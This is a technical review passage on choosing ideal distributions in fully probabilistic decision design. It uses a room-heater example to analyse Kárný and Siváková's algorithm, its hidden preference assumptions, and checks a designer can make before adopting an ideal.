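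The 2013 rule uses this order. Kárný notes that the axiomatic justification covers sets defined by averages. These include wishes about probabilities, since the probability of an event is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. He also refers to a generalisation that covers other sets, such as all distributions within a given divergence of a known one. However, applying the axioms to an ideal requires accepting that wishes are evidence about an unknown distribution in the person's mind. People who have no settled preference between some outcomes have no such distribution.

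The axioms don't justify minimising over the second argument, and the 2019 rule violates the axiom about independent systems. Suppose a house has two rooms that don't affect each other, each with its own heater, and the person wants each room comfortable 90% of the time. Solving the two problems separately and multiplying the ideals gives a probability of 0.81 that both rooms are comfortable and 0.01 that neither is, with a total divergence of 2 × 0.311 = 0.622. Solving them together gives probabilities of 0.826 and 0.026, with a divergence of 0.557.

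The joint solution makes one room more likely to be comfortable when the other is, although neither the wishes nor the equipment connects the rooms. In this example both heaters still run constantly, so only the ideal changes. Minimising D(q||P) would have kept the rooms independent. Independence was also the deciding argument for using the Kullback-Leibler divergence to choose a strategy for a given ideal, but that argument doesn't extend to choosing the ideal. The case for the 2019 rule must therefore rest on its own argument about added wishes and on the rule's consistency with how the designer later compares strategies.

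### Other divergences

For a wish about one event with β strictly between 0 and 1, replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with another f-divergence makes little difference. Every f-divergence is smallest when the ideal rescales the strategy's distribution inside and outside the event. This minimum depends only on p and β, and it never increases as p rises towards β. Constant heating, with the ideal 0.025, 0.9, 0.075, is therefore a best choice for 90% comfort under any f-divergence.

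Prohibitions are different. *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design* uses the Tsallis divergence, which has an adjustable index t:

D_t(p||q) = (Σ pᵗ q¹⁻ᵗ − 1)/(t − 1).

As t approaches 1, this divergence becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The paper uses it to design a strategy for a given ideal, but a designer could also use it to select the ideal. For "never hot", the divergence at t = ½ is 0.103 if the heater is always off and 0.327 if it is always on. The designer can now rank the strategies, and the best one has the lowest achievable probability of a hot room. The drawback is that the divergence cannot exceed 2 at this index, so a forbidden outcome can be traded off against others.

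An index t above 1 makes the divergence more sensitive to events that are rare in the ideal. If the room is hot with probability 0.3 and the ideal probability is one in a million, the Kullback-Leibler term is 3.78 and the Tsallis term at t = 2 is 90,000. The paper nevertheless recommends an index above 1 for skewed or heavy-tailed problems, on the grounds that it makes the divergence less sensitive to rare events.

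The Tsallis divergence is also not additive. For two independent problems with divergences D₁ and D₂, the total is D₁ + D₂ + (t − 1)D₁D₂. Because of the product term, the best action at one step can depend on the divergence at other steps, so a single backward calculation no longer finds the best strategy. The paper repeats the backward calculation, each time using the previous round's strategy in some of the product terms and then mixing the new strategy with the old. An earlier version claimed to prove that this converges to a solution. The current version withdraws that claim and leaves open whether a solution exists and whether the procedure converges.

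### Computing the selection

Efficient methods exist for minimising a divergence over its first argument. *Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data* (Baaj and Marquis, 2026) uses one to train classifiers on uncertain labels. Each label states how plausible every class is, which sets upper and lower limits on the probabilities of groups of classes and fixes the order of the classes by probability. The method finds the distribution closest to the classifier's prediction among those that satisfy these constraints.

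It uses Dykstra's algorithm, which cycles repeatedly through the constraints, handling one at a time. Adjusting the distribution to meet one constraint can break another, so the algorithm also records its last correction for each constraint and undoes it before returning to that constraint. Without this record, the cycle could end at a distribution that meets every constraint but isn't the closest. A known theorem guarantees convergence, and Baaj and Marquis give explicit formulas for each adjustment. They note that the approach works for any closed, convex, non-empty set defined by linear limits on group totals and by ordering constraints. Many of the heater wishes have this form, including "comfortable at least 70% of the time". A strict wish such as "cold rather than hot" needs a small minimum gap to make the set closed.

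For the 2019 rule, a designer can alternate between the two minimisations, first finding the candidate closest to the current strategy, then the best strategy for that candidate, and repeating. Neither step can increase the divergence. For 90% comfort, the share of heating rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 88% over the first three rounds and approaches 100%. For comfort at least half the time, a start at 50% leads slowly to two thirds, while a start at 80% stays there because the divergence is already zero. When candidates tie, the starting strategy therefore determines how much the heater runs.

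## A full procedure for desired states and desired actions

Kárný and Siváková turned minimum-divergence selection into an algorithm for the common case where a user wants to reach certain states while using certain actions. They presented it at a conference in 2021, and Siváková and Kárný restated it in 2023 with a different scale for one parameter. The user names these states and actions, and the algorithm returns a single ideal distribution and the strategy that comes closest to it.

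In the heater example, the user might name "comfortable" as the desired state and "off" as the desired action, without saying how often either should occur. The algorithm aims for the highest probabilities the environment allows rather than for stated targets, so the request can't be contradictory or unachievable. The drawback is that the user can't require comfort "at least 70% of the time" or forbid a hot room outright.

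### Scoring the actions

The algorithm takes as input the sets of all states and actions, the desired states and actions, the environment model, the number of steps to plan for, a weight w and an exploration parameter ν. The weight sets how much preferences about actions count relative to preferences about states, and ν sets how strongly the strategy concentrates on the best-scoring actions.

In each state, every action a gets the score

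ρ(a) = (1 − w) × (probability that a leads to a desired state) + w × (1 if a is desired, 0 if not),

with w between 0 and 1. If an action rule chooses among the actions at random, its average score is (1 − w) times the probability of a desired state plus w times the probability of a desired action. Siváková (2022), in *User's Feedback in Preference Elicitation*, describes the aim as making this sum as large as possible.

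At w = 0, the scores are the probabilities of comfort, 0.6 for "on" and 0.3 for "off". If the user also desires "off" and w is 0.3, "off" scores 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51 and "on" scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The scores are equal at w = 3/13, or about 0.23.

The 2021 paper uses a simpler score, which adds w to the probability of a desired state without multiplying that probability by 1 − w. A weight W in the 2021 formula has the same effect as W/(1 + W) in the 2023 formula, so 0.3 becomes 3/13. A designer who copies 0.3 from one paper into the other's formula therefore gets a different controller. With a weight of 0.3, the controller treats the two heater settings alike under the 2021 formula but leans towards "off" under the 2023 formula.

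The theory assumes finite sets of states and actions. It also requires every allowed action to have a positive score in every state. On the 2023 scale, any action that isn't desired violates this requirement when w = 1, and any action with no chance of reaching a desired state in one step violates it when w = 0.

### Keeping every action possible

Maximising h = Σ rᴵ(a) exp(−d(a)) without further limits would put all the ideal action probability on one action, as it did for the wish for 90% comfort. The earlier requirement that every allowed action have a positive ideal probability prevents this.

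This requirement doesn't settle on one rule, because the designer can always increase h by moving a little more probability to the best action. Kárný and Siváková therefore also limit the p-norm of the rule,

||rᴵ||ₚ = (Σ rᴵ(a)ᵖ)^(1/p), with p > 1,

which grows as the rule concentrates on fewer actions. With two actions and p = 2, the sum of squares is 0.5 for even odds and 1 for certainty.

Siváková (2020), in *Algoritmický výběr dosažitelných preferencí*, a bachelor's thesis that preceded the algorithm, gives the argument for p = 2. The sum h is the inner product of two vectors, one containing the ideal action probabilities and the other the values exp(−d(a)). For vectors of fixed length, the inner product is largest when both point in the same direction, so rᴵ should be proportional to exp(−d). Hölder's inequality extends this to other values of p and gives

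rᴵ(a) ∝ exp(−ν d(a)), where ν = 1/(p − 1).

With p = 2, ν is 1. As p approaches 1, ν grows without limit and the rule puts nearly all the probability on the best action. When ν is close to 0, the actions are nearly equally likely. The formula works for any positive ν. The 2021 paper says in places that ν must exceed 1, but its experiments use ν = 1.

The norm bound explains the form of this rule but doesn't determine how concentrated the rule should be. Both conference papers require only a finite norm, which every rule has when there are finitely many actions. A specific bound would usually lead to a different rule, because the probabilities must also sum to one. With two actions, a limit of 0.82 on the sum of squares caps the better action's probability at 0.9, whatever the values of d. The published formula gives the true maximum only if the bound happens to equal the norm of the rule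 it produces. It is therefore safer to treat ν as a free parameter, and Kárný and Siváková adjust both ν and w from the user's feedback.

### Fitting the ideal outcomes to the scores

The designer now needs ideal outcomes that make rᴵ favour high-scoring actions. Applying the norm argument to the average score gives rᴵ(a) ∝ ρ(a)^ν. Since rᴵ(a) is also proportional to exp(−ν d(a)), the two agree if exp(−d(a)) is proportional to ρ(a). With ā for the best-scoring action, this means

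d(a) = d(ā) + ln( ρ(ā)/ρ(a) ).

An action with half the best score must therefore have a divergence ln 2 higher than that of the best action.

This leaves d(ā) to be chosen, and the algorithm takes the smallest value for which suitable ideal outcomes exist. Because d(a) includes the divergence expected from later steps, it can't be less than the average of −ln h(s′) over the next states s′. The smallest value of d(ā) that satisfies this for every action is

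d(ā) = max over a of [ ln( ρ(a)/ρ(ā) ) − Σ m(s′|a) ln h(s′) ].

At the last step, h is 1 everywhere, so d(ā) is 0. For the heater with w = 0, this gives d(on) = 0 and d(off) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

To produce these divergences, the algorithm reweights the modelled outcomes:

mᴵ(s′|a) = m(s′|a) exp(−e m(s′|a)) / Z(e), where Z(e) = Σ m(s′|a) exp(−e m(s′|a)).

The number e is different for each action and state. Substituting this mᴵ into the definition of d gives

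d(a) = Σ m ln( m/[h mᴵ] ) = e Σ m² + ln Z(e) − Σ m ln h,

so e has to solve

e Σ m² + ln Z(e) = d(a) + Σ m ln h.

The 2021 paper gives an equivalent equation. The 2023 version has an extra term on the right-hand side, −Σ m ln m, which is the entropy of the modelled outcomes. That term doesn't follow from the definition of d and appears to be an error.

The left side is zero at e = 0 and rises in both directions, so the equation has two solutions whenever the right side is positive. For "on" the right side is zero, so e is 0 and the ideal outcomes are the modelled ones. For "off" there are two possible ideals.

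| Outcomes when off | Cold | Comfortable | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Ideal with e = 6.22 | 0.126 | 0.406 | 0.469 |
| Ideal with e = −8.29 | 0.958 | 0.040 | 0.003 |

Kárný and Siváková start their numerical search at e = 1.2, which leads to the positive solution. Both ideals have the same divergence and so give the same strategy, although neither expresses a wish for comfort very well.

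If the environment model gives all outcomes the same probability, this reweighting has no effect, because it multiplies every probability by the same factor. In that case, the algorithm makes the ideal probabilities proportional to exp(−e o(s′)). The designer can pick any numbers o(s′) that sum to zero and aren't all zero.

The algorithm leaves a remaining divergence of 0.182 so that "off" counts as worse than "on". Copying the modelled outcomes for both heater settings into the ideal would reduce this divergence to zero, but then there would be no reason to prefer heating.

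### The strategy as a power of the score

The best strategy for an ideal is proportional to rᴵ(a) exp(−d(a)), which here equals exp(−(ν + 1) d(a)) up to a constant. Since exp(−d(a)) is proportional to ρ(a), the strategy is

rᴼ(a) = ρ(a)^(ν+1) / Σ ρ(b)^(ν+1),

where the sum runs over all allowed actions b. Neither conference paper writes the strategy this way, but the formula follows directly from their equations. It also shows that a designer who only wants the strategy doesn't need to solve for e.

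For the heater with w = 0 and ν = 1, the squared scores are 0.36 and 0.09, so the heater runs 80% of the time. With ν = 5, the formula raises the scores to the sixth power, and the heater runs 98.5% of the time. The next table adds the wish for "off" and varies its weight.

| w | Score of "off" | Score of "on" | Heater on, ν = 1 | Room comfortable, ν = 1 | Heater on, ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
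| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 80% | 54% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 68% | 50% | 91% |
| 3/13 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 40% | 42% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 18% | 35% | 1% |

This strategy moves gradually from one setting to the other as the weight w changes, unlike the earlier method of copying the marginals of one decision. A higher ν makes this transition steeper around w = 3/13.

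The formula also helps find misprints in the 2021 algorithm. One line has the best score in both the numerator and the denominator of ρ(ā)/ρ(a). As written, it would give every action the same divergence, so the controller would choose at random. Another line omits the factor that makes rᴵ sum to one, so it would give "on" a probability of 1.2 and "off" 0.3. Rescaling these numbers gives the correct 80% and 20%.

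To approximate "never hot", the user can name cold and comfortable as the desired states. The scores at w = 0 are 0.9 for "off" and 0.7 for "on". With ν = 1, the heater still runs 38% of the time. The room is hot 18% of the time, although leaving the heater off would reduce that share to 10%. The algorithm therefore treats a prohibition as a mild preference unless ν is large.

The number of available actions matters too. Suppose one action leads to a desired state with probability 0.6 and six others do so with probability 0.3. At ν = 1, the strategy chooses the best action only 40% of the time and one of the six weaker actions the other 60%. At ν = 5, it chooses the best action 91% of the time. This may partly explain a result in Siváková and Kárný's simulated heating system, which has seven actions. When they wanted state 6 and set ν to 1, that state seldom occurred. Of the many other values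 they tried, ν = 5 made it occur most often.

The same simulations show the effect of w. With state 8 as the desired state, ν = 1 and w = 0, the system was in state 8 in 440 of 800 steps and the controller used action 4 in 170. When Siváková and Kárný made action 4 desired and set w to 0.3, the count for state 8 fell to 335 and the count for action 4 rose to 698.

A weight of 0.3 has such a large effect because the system has 15 states, so the probability of reaching any particular one is often small. The controller might start with a model in which all 15 are equally likely after any action. Each action then has a 1/15 probability of reaching state 8, while the desired action, action 4, gets an extra 0.3. At ν = 1, the formula gives action 4 a probability of 90% and each of the others 1.6%, so the controller would learn slowly about the others.

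Larger weights can stop exploration almost entirely. With a weight of 10 on the 2021 scale, Kárný and Siváková's controller used the desired action in all 500 steps of a simulation. They report the same behaviour for every weight of 1 or more, and call it dangerous because the strategy no longer explores. Every action still had a positive probability, but that doesn't ensure the controller will try each one in a useful time.

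### Why planning further ahead changes nothing

The power formula doesn't contain h, the function that carries the consequences of later steps backwards. In this algorithm, h affects d(a) only through d(ā), which is the same for every action in a given state and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The scores depend only on the action and the next state, so the strategy accounts for only one step ahead, however many steps the designer specifies.

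This follows from the formulas in the two conference papers, though neither paper mentions it. The 2021 simulations planned 100 steps ahead and the 2023 simulations planned two, but planning one step ahead would have given the same strategy for the same learned model. With 15 states and 7 actions, a 100-step plan requires finding 10,500 values of e, none of which affects what the controller does.

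Looking only one step ahead can lead to poor decisions. Suppose action A leads to a desired state with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a trap. Action B leads to the desired state with probability 0.5 and otherwise back to the start for another try. The desired state is permanent, and the chance of leaving the trap is one in a million per step under either action. The probability that at least one of ten tries of B succeeds is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

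With w = 0 and ν = 1, the procedure chooses A with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.25), or 59%, at every horizon. It reaches the desired state within ten steps only 70% of the time. Raising ν to 5 lowers the success rate to 66%, because the procedure then chooses A more often. Choosing between the actions by tossing a fair coin would succeed 73% of the time.

The values of h show why the algorithm doesn't avoid the trap. Both actions in the trap have the same tiny score, so neither is worse than the best available one. At the last step, both divergences are therefore zero and h is 1, as in the desired state. At the start the scores differ and h is 0.92, so by this measure the start is slightly worse than the trap.

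Fully probabilistic design doesn't have this limitation in general. Kárný and Molnárová prove the general backward calculation, in which later steps affect the choice of action. They leave it to future work to combine their results with this way of choosing the ideal. The next table compares three ideals by how often the strategy chooses A at the start. The fixed ideal gives the desired state a probability of 0.98 at every step, the other two states 0.01 each, and the actions equal probabilities. The ideal in the 2020 thesis instead has to make the desired state at least as probable as any other, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the environment model.

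| Ideal | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.98 for the desired state | 61% | 33% | 13% | 0.0001% |
| 2020 thesis | 50% | 43% | 38% | 12% |
| 2021 and 2023 procedure | 59% | 59% | 59% | 59% |

In the thesis, Siváková ignores later steps when choosing the ideal, because including them was mostly too hard, but includes them when calculating the strategy. Siváková justifies this shortcut as minimising an upper bound on the divergence, but it is a lower bound, since leaving out later steps can only reduce the total. The resulting strategy still takes the trap into account. The later algorithm also includes later steps when choosing the ideal, which makes them cancel.

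The later algorithm is better than the thesis method for decisions whose effects appear at once. When the user wants comfort, it would run the heater 80% of the time, compared with only 53% for the thesis method. In one of the thesis's simulations, each of three actions led to its own state with probability 0.9, and the user wanted one of those states. An ideal set by hand, which gave the desired state probability 0.99, did better than the one the thesis method computed. Siváková attributes this mainly to the clear preference and the simple system. If the controller knows the environment model exactly, it chooses the right action 56% of the time with the thesis method, 98% with the hand-set ideal and 99% with the later algorithm at ν = 1.

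Slow systems cause problems even without traps. Suppose a very cold house needs three hours of heating to become comfortable. Neither action can make it comfortable within the first hour, so at w = 0 both score zero and the algorithm's conditions fail. A controller that learns from counts can avoid the zeros by starting with a small positive count for every transition. But the scores then depend on those starting counts and on how often the controller has tried each action, not on whether heating brings the house closer to comfort.

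A designer could name the intermediate temperatures as desired too, though the algorithm would then treat a cool room as no worse than a comfortable one. The designer could instead change the score from the probability of a desired state at the next step to the probability of reaching one within a longer period. In the trap example, the chance of success within ten steps is 0.6 after starting with A and up to 0.999 after starting with B. With these scores, the strategy would choose A 27% of the time at ν = 1 and 4% at ν = 5. Raising ν would then help, because the action with the higher score would also be better in the long run.

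## Preferences the selection adds that nobody expressed

Siváková and Kárný write that minimum-divergence selection "ensures that no preferences are added" to the person's own. In the introduction to their 2021 paper, Kárný and Siváková ask only that the selected ideal add as little as possible. The heater example supports this weaker requirement and contradicts the stronger claim, although the stronger claim is right about one thing.

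### What the claim gets right

Because the selected candidate leaves the least divergence, any other would demand at least as large a departure from what the equipment can do.

For 90% comfort, the selected ideal gives cold, comfortable and hot the probabilities 0.025, 0.9 and 0.075, and constant heating leaves a divergence of 0.311. If a designer instead split the remaining 10% evenly between cold and hot because that seemed fairer, the divergence would be 0.364. The extra 0.052 comes entirely from moving probability from hot to cold, which the person never requested.

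The even split is also less neutral than it looks. When the comparison leaves out the actions ("leave to the fate"), using an ideal is equivalent to assigning each outcome a loss of ln(m/mᴵ), where m is the outcome's modelled probability and mᴵ is its ideal probability. With the heater on, the losses are as follows.

| Ideal | Loss for cold | Loss for comfortable | Loss for hot |
|---|---|---|---|
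| Selected: 0.025, 0.9, 0.075 | 1.39 | −0.41 | 1.39 |
| Even split: 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 1.79 |

For this heater, the selected ideal adds no preference between cold and hot, because it penalises them equally. The even split penalises hot more.

The idea comes from reasoning about beliefs. Kárný and Siváková describe their rule as a "preference-focused twin" of the principle that new information should change a distribution as little as possible. *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (2013) defends that principle on the grounds that it minimises information in the ordinary sense of the word. In one example, someone thinks they hear growling behind a door and raises the probability of a tiger there from 0.5 to 0.8. The principle leaves all probabilities conditional on there being a tiger unchanged. If the listener thought a tiger would be old rather than young with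 probability 0.75, they should still think so, because the growl carries no information about age.

The principle has critics even when it is applied only to beliefs. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, reviewed the proofs that it is the only consistent method and found them either flawed or dependent on unreasonably strong assumptions. Applying it to goals raises a further problem. The listener already believed something about the tiger's age, so keeping that belief adds nothing. But the heater's outcomes are not already goals, so copying them into an ideal treats what happens as what the person wants.

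Some added preferences are unavoidable. Armstrong (2016), in *What does an imperfect agent want?*, observes that an AI system trying to establish human preferences without a perfect model of them needs some process to fill the gaps. In practice, it therefore matters what a given method adds and whether the person would object to it.

### Vague wishes settle where they are easiest to meet

Suppose the person asks for comfort "60 to 90% of the time". Constant heating achieves exactly 60%, so an ideal with 60% comfort leaves no divergence. An ideal with 75% leaves 0.054 and one with 90% leaves 0.311, so the rule selects 60%. A designer can change the 90 to 70 or 99 and the rule will still select 60%, which shows that the upper end of the range has no influence.

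Whether this matters depends on what the person meant. Someone who is equally happy with any figure in the range loses nothing. Another person might mean that 60% is the least they would accept, and a third might not know which figure suits them, but the rule gives all three the same target.

With the present heater they also get the same behaviour, since an ideal of 90% would lead to constant heating too. But if a better heater has a setting that makes the room comfortable 90% of the time, any mixture of settings that keeps comfort between 60% and 90% leaves no divergence, so the rule ranks 60% comfort equal to 90%.

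The best defence of the general rule is that a range states what the person accepts, so a rule that raised 60 to 90 would add a demand the person never made. That is a fair defence of the general rule, but Kárný and Siváková's algorithm for desired states does add such a demand, because it treats "I want this state" as a request for the highest probability available. A vague wish therefore leads to the least demanding target under the general rule and the most demanding one under the algorithm, although the person chose neither.

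Conditional wishes show the tendency to select easily achieved ideals more clearly. Someone who says "if the heater runs, comfortable nine times in ten" presumably wants the heating to work well, but the easiest way to comply is never to heat. The condition then never applies, so the ideal can copy the outcomes of leaving the heater off, and the remaining divergence is zero. The selected goal is a room that is cold 60% of the time. Requiring a positive ideal probability for heating hardly helps, because the divergence keeps falling as that probability shrinks towards zero.

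The Judy Benjamin problem, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen posed in 1981, shows a milder version of this effect. Judy is lost in a region with a Red and a Blue territory. Each territory contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. She then hears by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters area.

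The message seems to give no information about whether Judy is in Red or Blue. But if x is the new probability of Red, the divergence from Judy's earlier beliefs is

x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x)) + 0.131x.

The last term is the amount added by changing the odds within Red from even to 3 to 1. Lowering x reduces this term, so the minimum lies at x = 0.467 instead of 0.5, and Blue becomes more likely than Red. According to *Probability Update* (2013), most people have a strong intuition that this is wrong. The intuitive answer keeps each Blue area at 1/4 and gives the Red areas 3/8 and 1/8. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) reports that Grove and Halpern obtained this answer by ordinary conditioning on a richer set of possibilities that includes headquarters sending the message as an event.

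Kárný's 2013 rule minimises the divergence with its arguments in the same order as in Judy's problem, and has a similar effect on the heater. If the estimated best strategy heats half the time, the conditional wish lowers the ideal probability of heating to 44%. The 2019 rule lowers it to zero, because it can choose the strategy as well as the ideal.

The designer translated the wish badly and should have asked for comfort overall. That correction solves the problem once someone notices it, but the remaining divergence doesn't reveal the mistake because it is zero, the best possible value.

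### The heater's side effects become part of the goal

The ideal selected for 90% comfort makes a hot room three times as likely as a cold one, because constant heating does. As the losses above show, this ratio is neutral in the original house, but it is no longer neutral when the designer uses the ideal elsewhere.

A second house has two heating settings, and both make the room comfortable 60% of the time. With the cooler setting, the room is cold 35% of the time and hot 5% of the time. With the hotter setting, those two figures are swapped. The person has said nothing that favours either setting.

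If the designer reuses the ideal 0.025, 0.9, 0.075 for both actions, the cooler setting has a divergence of

0.35 ln(0.35/0.025) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.075) = 0.660,

and the same calculation gives 0.331 for the hotter one. With even odds on the actions, the weights are exp(−0.660) = 0.517 and exp(−0.331) = 0.719, so the strategy picks the hotter setting 58% of the time. The next table repeats the test with two other ideals. One of them comes from a mirror-image heater, which would leave the first house cold 30% of the time and hot 10%.

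| Ideal reused in the second house | Hotter setting, even odds on actions | Hotter setting, actions left to the fate |
|---|---|---|
| From the original heater: 0.025, 0.9, 0.075 | 58% | 100% |
| Even split: 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 50% | either setting |
| From the mirror-image heater: 0.075, 0.9, 0.025 | 42% | 0% |

The person expressed the same wish each time. Only the heater in their previous house differed, and that difference can determine whether the new house is always or never on the hotter setting.

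In this example, the designer can solve the problem by selecting a new ideal for the new house. Either setting then leaves 0.311, so the rule favours neither. Alternatively, the designer can carry over the losses instead of the ideal. With losses of 1.39 for cold or hot and −0.41 for comfort, both settings have the same average loss.

Kárný considers the dependence on the environment an advantage. The 2013 chapter contrasts ideals whose form follows from the environment model with utilities, which designers create ad hoc, without reference to any model. Designers can avoid the mistake in the table by recalculating the ideal with each new model, as Kárný does, instead of storing it as a record of the person's taste.

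### An ideal that does not describe the wish

A more basic problem with the algorithm for desired states and actions is that its ideal can fail to describe what the person wants, even in the environment the algorithm was made for. In the earlier example, with comfort desired, w = 0 and ν = 1, exactly two values of e solve the equation for reweighting the modelled outcomes after "off". There are no others because the left side of the equation is convex. Its second derivative is the variance of the modelled probabilities under the reweighted distribution, which is positive.

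Both e ≈ 6.2 and e ≈ −8.3 lead to heating 80% of the time, but they give different ideals. The first is 0.13, 0.41, 0.47, which makes a hot room the most likely outcome, and the second is 0.96, 0.04, 0.003, which makes a cold room almost certain. Kárný and Siváková do not report these results, which are calculated from the published formulas. They refer to "the existing solution" of the equation, which implies that it has only one.

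This happens because the reweighting depends only on how probable each outcome is, not on which outcome the person desires. The desired state affects only the scores of the actions. Suppose that with the heater off, the room would be cold with probability 0.55, comfortable with 0.30 and hot with 0.15. Heating would then double the chances of a comfortable room, to 0.60, and of a hot room, to 0.30. A person who wants comfort and a person who wants a hot room would get identical ideals. Giving them the same strategy is reasonable, since heating helps both equally, but nobody could tell from the ideal which outcome each person wanted.

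In an unchanged house, the ideal can be treated as just an intermediate result, because the person only experiences the strategy. To see what can happen after a change, suppose insulation shifts the outcome probabilities with the heater off from 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5, 0.1, and the designer keeps the old ideal.

| Ideal after "off" | Heater on before insulation | Heater on after insulation |
|---|---|---|
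| e = 6.2: 0.13, 0.41, 0.47 | 80% | 75% |
| e = −8.3: 0.96, 0.04, 0.003 | 80% | 88% |
| New run of the algorithm after the change | 80% | 59% |

With the ideal from e = −8.3, making the unheated room more comfortable leads to more heating. In that ideal, the room is cold when the heater is off, so added comfort counts as a deviation.

A designer can avoid both odd ideals without changing the strategy, because many distributions have the divergence of ln 2 that the algorithm needs for "off". One of them raises the probability of comfort from 0.3 to 0.832 and keeps cold and hot in their modelled ratio, at 0.144 and 0.024. This at least records that the person wanted comfort. It still becomes outdated when the house changes, and after insulation it leads to heating 73% of the time instead of 59%.

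### Settings for exploration and balance are preferences too

Kárný and Siváková divide their algorithm's inputs into those that directly describe the decision problem, such as the desired states, and "more technical" ones, the weight w and the exploration parameter ν. The technical inputs can change the behaviour as much as the stated wishes do.

The 2021 simulations scored each step from 0 for action 4, the desired one, to 3 for the actions furthest from it. With no preference about actions, the total over 500 steps was 576. Adding a preference for action 4 with a weight of 0.3 reduced the total to 134. A weight of 10 reduced it to 0, but the system reached the desired state less often. The last two runs had the same stated preferences and differed only in the weight.

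Comparing total prices does not settle which weight is right either, because adding the prices together requires the same trade-off that the weight expresses. In Siváková and Kárný's later simulations, which also put a price on states, raising w from 0 to 0.3 and naming action 4 as desired reduced the price of actions from 1,086 to 181 but raised the price of states from 370 to 475. The total price was lower with w = 0.3, at 656 compared with 1,456. But if a unit of the state price mattered more than 8.6 times as much as a unit of the action price, w = 0 would be better.

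The exploration parameter also expresses a taste, in this case for variety. The algorithm's strategy, proportional to ρ(a)^(ν+1), is the one that maximises

Σ r(a) ln ρ(a) + H(r)/(ν + 1),

where ρ(a) is the score of action a and H(r) is the entropy of the strategy r, which is larger when the strategy spreads its choices more evenly. The factor 1/(ν + 1) sets the value of variety, which is one half at ν = 1 and one sixth at ν = 5.

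Varying its actions helps the controller learn. Kárný expected this exploration to fade as the estimates improve, but with a fixed ν it does not. The formula uses the estimated scores but not their uncertainty, so even with a perfect model of the heater, the controller still leaves it off 20% of the time at ν = 1. The room is then comfortable 54% of the time instead of 60%, so a person who asked only for a comfortable room loses nearly an hour and a half of comfort a day without having agreed to it.

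The algorithm's two inputs are at least explicit, and its designers do not present them as neutral. They write that the best values depend on the person's subjective preferences and even emotions, and they let the person's feedback adjust those values. But leaving ν at 1 because no feedback has arrived is still a choice made on the person's behalf.

### Goals that depend on what is possible

Several of these additions are open to an objection of principle, because decision theory normally keeps what a person wants separate from what the person can have. *Decision Theory Made Relevant* (Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony, 2018) lists two ways of confusing them, which theorists typically regard as failures of rationality. Wishful thinking is believing that something is possible because one wants it, and sour grapes is believing that something is undesirable because one can't have it. Minimum-divergence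 selection looks like a formal version of sour grapes, since the goal depends on the environment model.

In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a 1983 book, Jon Elster calls preferences "adaptive" when people adjust them to what is possible for them. The title comes from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster criticizes utilitarianism, which judges an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if it is kept from the grapes, because it thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because it expects not to get them, so its opinion can hardly justify keeping them away.

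In the heater example, the selected ideal can also adapt to what is achievable, and it can adapt more when the request is vaguer. Suppose a tenant asks for comfort "40 to 90% of the time", and the landlord replaces a heater that could achieve 60% with one that can achieve only 45%. A new selection finds an ideal that the weaker heater meets exactly. The remaining divergence is zero before and after the replacement, so by this measure the tenant has lost nothing. If the tenant had asked for at least 90%, the divergence would have risen from 0.311 to 0.626, which would have revealed the loss.

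An ideal distribution can also rank an unreachable result too low, as the fox did when he called the grapes sour. As shown earlier, a controller with an ideal of 60% comfort prefers a setting that gives 60% to one that gives 90%. This is more than giving up on an unreachable goal, because it treats the better result as worse. It may be wise to stop wanting what one can't have, but it is a mistake to misjudge how good it is. Elster opens the chapter with a similar distinction from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who says that the fox's words would be good Buddhism if they did not rest on an illusion about the grapes.

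The designer also differs from the fox. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the adaptation Elster describes is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of having desires that one can't fulfil. A designer adapts the goal by an open calculation and can keep the original wish, so anyone can repeat the calculation when circumstances change. This supports the strongest reply to the objection, which is that the ideal is a tool for choosing actions in one environment, so a different environment calls for a different ideal while the person's wishes stay the same.

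The reply works for choosing actions in a given house, provided the designer keeps the wishes and selects again. It does not help with choosing between houses or deciding whether a better heater is worth its price. Those decisions require one standard that applies to both environments, and separately selected ideals do not supply it. For the wish "60 to 90%", a heater that can reach 60% and one that can reach 90% both leave zero divergence. *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* finds a related difficulty in formal models of adaptive preferences, which have trouble relating decisions people make in different situations.

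The strength of even a firm wish depends on the environment. For the wish to be "comfortable at least 90% of the time", the gap between the losses for discomfort and comfort is 1.79 if the heater's best setting achieves 60%, 0.81 if it achieves 80%, and zero if it achieves 90%. This suits a person who considers 90% enough. But for someone who values every extra hour of comfort equally and has to weigh it against an electricity bill, the heater's quality changes the trade-off.

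### Checks before adopting an ideal

A designer can look for these additions with a few calculations and questions.

- Move each number in the wishes up and down and select again. If a number has no effect, ask the person what they meant by it.
- For each conditional wish, check whether the selected ideal avoids the condition, for example by never heating.
- For each action, divide every ideal probability by the modelled one. Outcomes that the person did not distinguish should have equal ratios, and desired outcomes should have the highest. In the ideal with e = 6.2, the ratio for hot is about 22 times the ratio for cold.
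- Try the ideal in an environment that differs only in ways the person has expressed no view about. If the strategy favours one side, do not reuse the ideal there.
- Vary w and ν, and show the person the results in hours of comfort and hours of heating.
- Store the original wishes with the ideal and the environment model. Select again when the model changes, and use the wishes, not the ideal, to judge new equipment.

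## Tuning the free parameters from user feedback, and how well it worked

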